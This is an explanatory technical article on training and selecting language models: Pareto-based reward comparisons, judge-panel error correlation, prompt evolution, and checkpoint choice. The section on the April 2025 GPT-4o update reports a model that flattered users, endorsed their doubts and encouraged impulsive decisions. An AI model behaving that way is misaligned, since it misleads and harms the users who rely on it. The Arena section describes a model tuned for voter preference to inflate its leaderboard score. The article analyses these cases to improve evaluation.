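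Divisors from 2 to 60 give about 5.5 million possible programs, only two of which are completely correct. Training was limited to 512,000 sampled programs, in groups of eight. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% probability of writing a correct program.

| Training signal | Divisors 3 and 5 | Divisors 3 and 7 | Divisors 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLPO with Pareto comparisons | 5 | 5 | 5 |
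| POLPO with comparisons by pass rate | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GRPO with pass-rate reward | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GRPO with all-pass reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Pareto comparisons, POLPO needed between 96,000 and 100,000 programs on average. Replacing GRPO with the ranking likelihood let more runs reach the threshold, even when the pass rate still determined the order (second row). Using Pareto comparisons instead of the pass rate then made training faster and more reliable.

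A policy can have a high average pass rate and still almost always fail one check, as in the case of 3 and 11. After 153,600 programs, the policies trained with GRPO on the pass rate passed 98.07% of checks on average, but their probability of passing the check for input 33 was 0.03%, compared with 99.28% for POLPO. Only one of the sixty inputs, 33, is a multiple of both 3 and 11, so a program that fails only that check still passes 98.3% of the checks.

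The structure of the program suggests why training got stuck there. A program that tests for 3 first and 11 second returns "Fizz" for 33 and passes 59 checks. A correct program must test for 33 first. A program that tests for 33 and then for 3, but has no useful third branch, fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55 and passes 56 checks. It needs only a working third branch to be correct, yet the pass rate ranks it below the first program. Neither program Pareto-dominates the other, so training that uses Pareto dominance does not push the policy away from the second.

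### Results on ordinary tasks

The gains were smaller on ordinary programming problems, such as those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 44.7% of them after training with POLPO and 42.5% after GRPO with the pass-rate reward. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 67.9% and 66.6%, respectively. POLPO with comparisons by pass rate reached 67.4% on the larger model, and its results varied by about two points between training runs, so the 0.5-point advantage of Pareto comparisons there may be due to chance.

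On IFM5, where answers must follow up to five instructions at once, POLPO satisfied every instruction for 61.3% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for GRPO with the pass-rate reward. A simpler method that trained on each Pareto comparison separately reached 61.0%, so most of the improvement on this task seems to come from using Pareto comparisons rather than from treating them jointly.

POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no answer dominates another. Dominance becomes rare when there are many unrelated objectives, as the earlier calculations showed. Checks on a single program are often related, which makes dominance more likely, but a long list of independent requirements could leave many groups without a usable comparison.

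### What wrong verdicts would do

Yamashita and colleagues do not add errors to the verdicts. This is reasonable for FizzBuzz, because a simple program gives the same result every time it runs on a fixed input. It would be less reasonable if a language model judged whether an answer was polite, or if a test sometimes failed because a server was slow.

The effect of such errors can be estimated with an original calculation. Suppose one program truly passes all $K$ checks, its rival fails exactly one, and each verdict is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. On a check that both pass, the rival appears to win if the better program's verdict is wrong and the rival's is right, which has probability $e(1-e)$. The probability that this happens on at least one of the $K-1$ shared checks is

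$$1-\big[1-e(1-e)\big]^{K-1}.$$

With an error rate of 1%, the dominance disappears in about 9% of pairs with ten checks and about 44% with sixty. It disappears in another 2% of pairs with ten checks and 1% with sixty because the two programs get identical verdicts. A single error can break a dominance relation, so dominance becomes much less reliable as the list of checks grows, even if each check is right 99% of the time.

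The pass rate is affected differently. For the same pair with sixty checks and a 1% error rate, the results are:

| Comparison | Better program ahead | No order | Rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 55% | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| Pass rate | 70% | 22% | 8% |

Pareto dominance misses more of the correct comparisons than the pass rate does, but it seldom reverses one. Training with it would therefore need more samples, though few of its comparisons for such a pair would be wrong. The pass rate orders more pairs, and about one in ten of those orders is wrong.

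Repeating the checks can restore the lost comparisons if the errors are independent each time. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.03%, and with sixty checks, the dominance then disappears in less than 2% of pairs. This triples the amount of checking and doesn't correct a test whose expected answer is wrong. Such a test doesn't affect the comparison if both programs fail it, but if the rival gives the same wrong answer as the test, it will appear to win that check every time.

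### Prompts that survive by solving a few questions

Pareto selection can also choose among prompts, leaving the model's weights unchanged. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a prompt optimiser published by Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, uses a language model to revise prompts based on what went wrong under them. It uses Pareto-based selection to keep a varied set of prompts for the next round.

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GEPA to help train a model on mathematics problems that it solves so rarely that GRPO learns little from them. The method collects the problems with at most one success in six attempts and evolves prompts that help the model solve them. It then trains the model to produce the successful solutions without those prompts.

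On one set of 5,000 training problems, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 63.0%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with the same total number of attempts. Replacing GEPA with a single round of reflection gave only 50.4%, so the longer search mattered. But that comparison removed both the repeated rewriting and the Pareto selection, so it does not show how much the selection contributed.

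The rewards come from comparing final answers with known solutions. Lu and colleagues treat these rewards as exact, but each attempt is a random draw. If the model solves a problem half the time, there is an 11% chance that it succeeds at most once in six attempts, and the problem would then count as hard. This mistake mainly wastes some effort on an easier problem.

Luck can do more harm in the choice of prompts. Suppose each question counts as a separate objective, and forty prompts each have a 5% chance of solving a particular question. There is a 27% chance that exactly one of them solves it. No other prompt can then dominate that prompt, even if that prompt is worse on average. This is the same problem as in MAP-Elites, with questions in place of cells. Retesting the surviving prompts on the questions that kept them from being dominated would identify many that survived by luck.

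### Normalising each reward separately

Some methods keep a single total reward but put its parts on a common scale first. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2026, normalises each reward separately before adding them. In the version that Yamashita and colleagues used for comparison, the contribution of reward $k$ to answer $i$ is

$$z_{ik}=\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)},$$

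where $\bar r_k$ and $\operatorname{sd}(r_k)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the answers to the same prompt. A reward with a wide range then has no more influence than one with a narrow range.

Putting rewards on equal scales does not remove the correlation between them. If two helpfulness rewards are almost identical and there is one safety reward, the sum counts helpfulness twice. Normalising the total afterwards changes its size but not the two-to-one weighting. Any error the two helpfulness rewards share, such as a preference for long answers, also counts twice. Under Pareto dominance, adding an exact copy of a reward changes nothing, because an answer that scores higher on one also scores higher on the other. Adding a noisy copy does some harm, because its errors can hide the fact that one answer dominates another.

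Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. Suppose eight answers are equally safe and their safety scores differ only by small random errors, while their helpfulness really varies. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives the two the same spread, so if they are uncorrelated, half the variance of the total is noise.

With pass-or-fail checks, a verdict gets the most weight when it differs from all the others in the group. If four of eight answers pass a check, each pass contributes 0.94, but if only one passes, it contributes 2.47. The larger weight is useful when the lone pass is a real discovery, but a wrong verdict that singles out one answer gets the same weight.

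In Yamashita and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model solved 36.5% of the MBPP problems when trained with GDPO, six percentage points fewer than with GRPO and the pass-rate reward. The larger model solved 66.6% with either method. These tests used exact verdicts, so noise in the checks cannot explain the difference. A fair test of separate normalisation with learned reward models would need to vary both the noise in each reward and the correlation between the rewards' errors.

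## Records of judge panels and released models

The calculations for panels of evaluators assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two members. Researchers have measured this correlation for language models, and some developers have described how they chose the models they released. This evidence is all observational. For the release decisions below, nobody tried a second selection method on the same candidates and compared the outcomes, and several causes usually acted at once. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

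### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine language models from seven families as judges. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, a judge had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with their majority.

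The error correlation between two judges averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for the effective number of evaluators, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent errors would produce less than one such pair. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51, and the panel was wrong 9% of the time when it was unanimous.

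Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last task is the closest to scoring a policy's outputs. Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so picking one at random would on average have been 4.5 points worse than using the panel.

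Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

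Some of this correlation may reflect unclear questions. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and judges that share a reasonable minority reading are all marked wrong. But the effective number of judges was only 2.67 even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the three sentence tasks. That comparison favours people, since the human majority defines the right answer.

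### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used a panel of judges to check labels for 12,726 synthetic product descriptions. The judges classified each description as supporting a stated value, such as "silver" for the colour, contradicting it or leaving it open. Seven models, each with three versions of the instructions, gave 21 judge configurations.

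The error correlation was 0.53 between configurations of the same model and 0.34 between different models. The overall average was 0.36, which makes the 21 configurations worth about 2.6 independent ones. Rewording the task for the same model changes some of its mistakes, but using a different model lowers the correlation more. By the formula, three configurations of one model are worth 1.5 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 89.9% of the time on average. Three different models are worth 1.8, and their majority vote was right 91.8% of the time on average.

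The full panel reached about 95%, three points above the best single configuration. This differs from Kohli's result, perhaps partly because of the reference labels. When the panel's majority agreed with the label from the program that generated a product's description, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review, which happened for 88.9% of products. From an audit of 400 such cases, they estimate that 2.1% of all final labels are wrong. On these mislabeled products, the panel counts as right and a judge that correctly disagreed with it counts as wrong, so the panel's real lead could be smaller than three points.

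### Stronger models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Among 71 models from one public leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

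Models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. A developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may therefore get a panel whose remaining mistakes overlap more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

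The correlation can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models on 568 questions, so the three are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation would remain even if the forecasters had nothing else in common, because a surprising outcome makes them all err in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models stronger than the judge lost points for correct answers on questions the judge had got wrong. A checkpoint that copied the judge's answers would score 100%, however often the judge was wrong. Because this error is persistent and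 differs between candidates, it can change which one a developer selects.

### How often a whole panel fails

The average correlation does not determine how often all the evaluators are wrong together. Suppose two panels each have three judges, A, B and C, and the questions fall into four equal groups:

| Questions | Wrong judges in panel 1 | Wrong judges in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | A | none |
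| Second quarter | B | A and B |
| Third quarter | C | A and C |
| Last quarter | A, B and C | B and C |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Every correlation is therefore zero, and both panels have an effective number of 3. But all three judges are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in panel 1 and on none in panel 2, and the majority vote is right 75% of the time in panel 1 and only 25% in panel 2. The effective number gives the variance of an average score, which is the same for both panels, but it can't be used to predict how often the majority vote is right or how often all the judges are wrong together.

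*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more models and then measures the discrepancy. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The discrepancy grew with the number of models and was absent for pairs, so it should matter less for a panel of five than for one of fifty.

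At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but every model failed the same ten after Chen removed the options. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, so a judging task with two or three possible verdicts may make the group look more capable than it is.

A developer has to measure the rate of joint failure on many questions with known answers. Even if a panel has no joint failures on 300 of them, the true rate could still be 1%.

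All these figures describe errors on single questions. Averaging a checkpoint's scores over many questions leaves mainly the error that depends on the checkpoint's usual style. If judges share that error, their errors may be more correlated across checkpoints than across questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

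The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

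Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone, and it released the model because the trial users had responded positively.

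The user trial gave only partly independent support for the training reward, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were among the things it measured. If people reward agreement in training data, they will probably reward it in a trial too, and a larger trial would only have measured that preference more precisely. Pareto selection on the existing scores would not have solved the problem either, because none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Only the testers provided evidence that did not depend on ratings or a fixed list of tests.

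OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over deception, personality problems or similar issues, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned to offer volunteers an early test phase and to give more weight to hands-on testing. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

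The case can't show how much the new reward signal contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its account gives no results for versions that left out one of them. It also can't show how far a developer should trust testers' doubts in general, which would require knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### Many private variants, one public score

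User votes also decide the rankings on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where developers can test unreleased models under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Only the scores of released models become public, so a developer can test many variants and release the one with the highest score, which is then subject to the winner's curse.

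Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several team members work at Cohere, which built the model and competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because selecting the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would then be more than 20 points too high on average.

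Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. Much of the difference between the two estimates therefore comes from the number of votes. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave larger gains, about 100 points from ten variants according to their summary and about 50 points from twenty according to their main text. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. Choosing a better variant reduces regret, and helping developers do so is a proper use of a benchmark. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it was probably real.

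New votes after the release correct the part of a model's overstated score that is due to luck. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, an 11-point overstatement after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. But new votes can't correct a bias that voters share. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Such a model may keep its high score however many people vote, without being better at what its users need.

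Willison objects that leaving the other variants' scores unpublished encourages developers to game the ranking and obscures how good they are at building useful models. An outsider who wants to correct for selection also needs to know how many variants a developer tested. Even Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so the advantage Meta gained, if any, is unknown.

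In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers more models, labeling any model that went through anonymous testing "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends.

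### How developers choose checkpoints

According to Arena's *FAQ*, AI companies test many variations before they release a model. Little is public about how they choose which one to release. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists the kinds of test that a candidate has to go through, but gives no thresholds, weights or number of candidates. Two technical reports from 2026, both from small developers, describe the choice in detail.

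*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a language model for Tamil. Before the pilot runs, its developers wrote down a rule for choosing a checkpoint. A checkpoint's translation scores had to be within one point of an earlier checkpoint's in both directions, it had to pass every test labelled "identity" or "crisis", and its tool-use score could not be lower than before. From the qualifying checkpoints, the developers would choose the earliest one within two points of the best chat score.

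No checkpoint met all the criteria. The developers waived one failed identity question, which led them to the checkpoint from step 700 of training. A manual check found that some old failures were gone but new ones had appeared. The first author made the final choice. The report lists the waiver among five departures from the written plans and says that the released model still fails the question.

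The two-point margin in this rule sensibly stops a tiny lead in a noisy chat score from deciding the choice. The condition on tools has no margin, so if the scores are noisy, a checkpoint exactly as good as the earlier one will fail it almost half the time. Each further condition without a margin makes it more likely that no checkpoint qualifies and that somebody who has already seen the results has to decide which condition to drop.

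*Paritok-4B* (2026) compares the last five checkpoints of a model that shortens the input to coding assistants, using several measures on 100 held-out examples. It reports that these measures favored step 2,200. The team released step 2,000 instead, because it was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads and it showed no structural fault. The final checkpoint had the best scores for overlap with the reference texts, but it compressed one type of input more than another when it should have done the opposite.

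Tests on real workloads can reveal faults that overlap scores miss, but four tests are very few. If five equally good checkpoints each had a 70% chance of passing any one test, independently, there would be a 40% chance that exactly one of them passed all four. The structural fault is stronger evidence against the final checkpoint than the number of passes is for step 2,000. Running the same four kinds of test on fresh workloads would show whether step 2,000 was better or just luckier.
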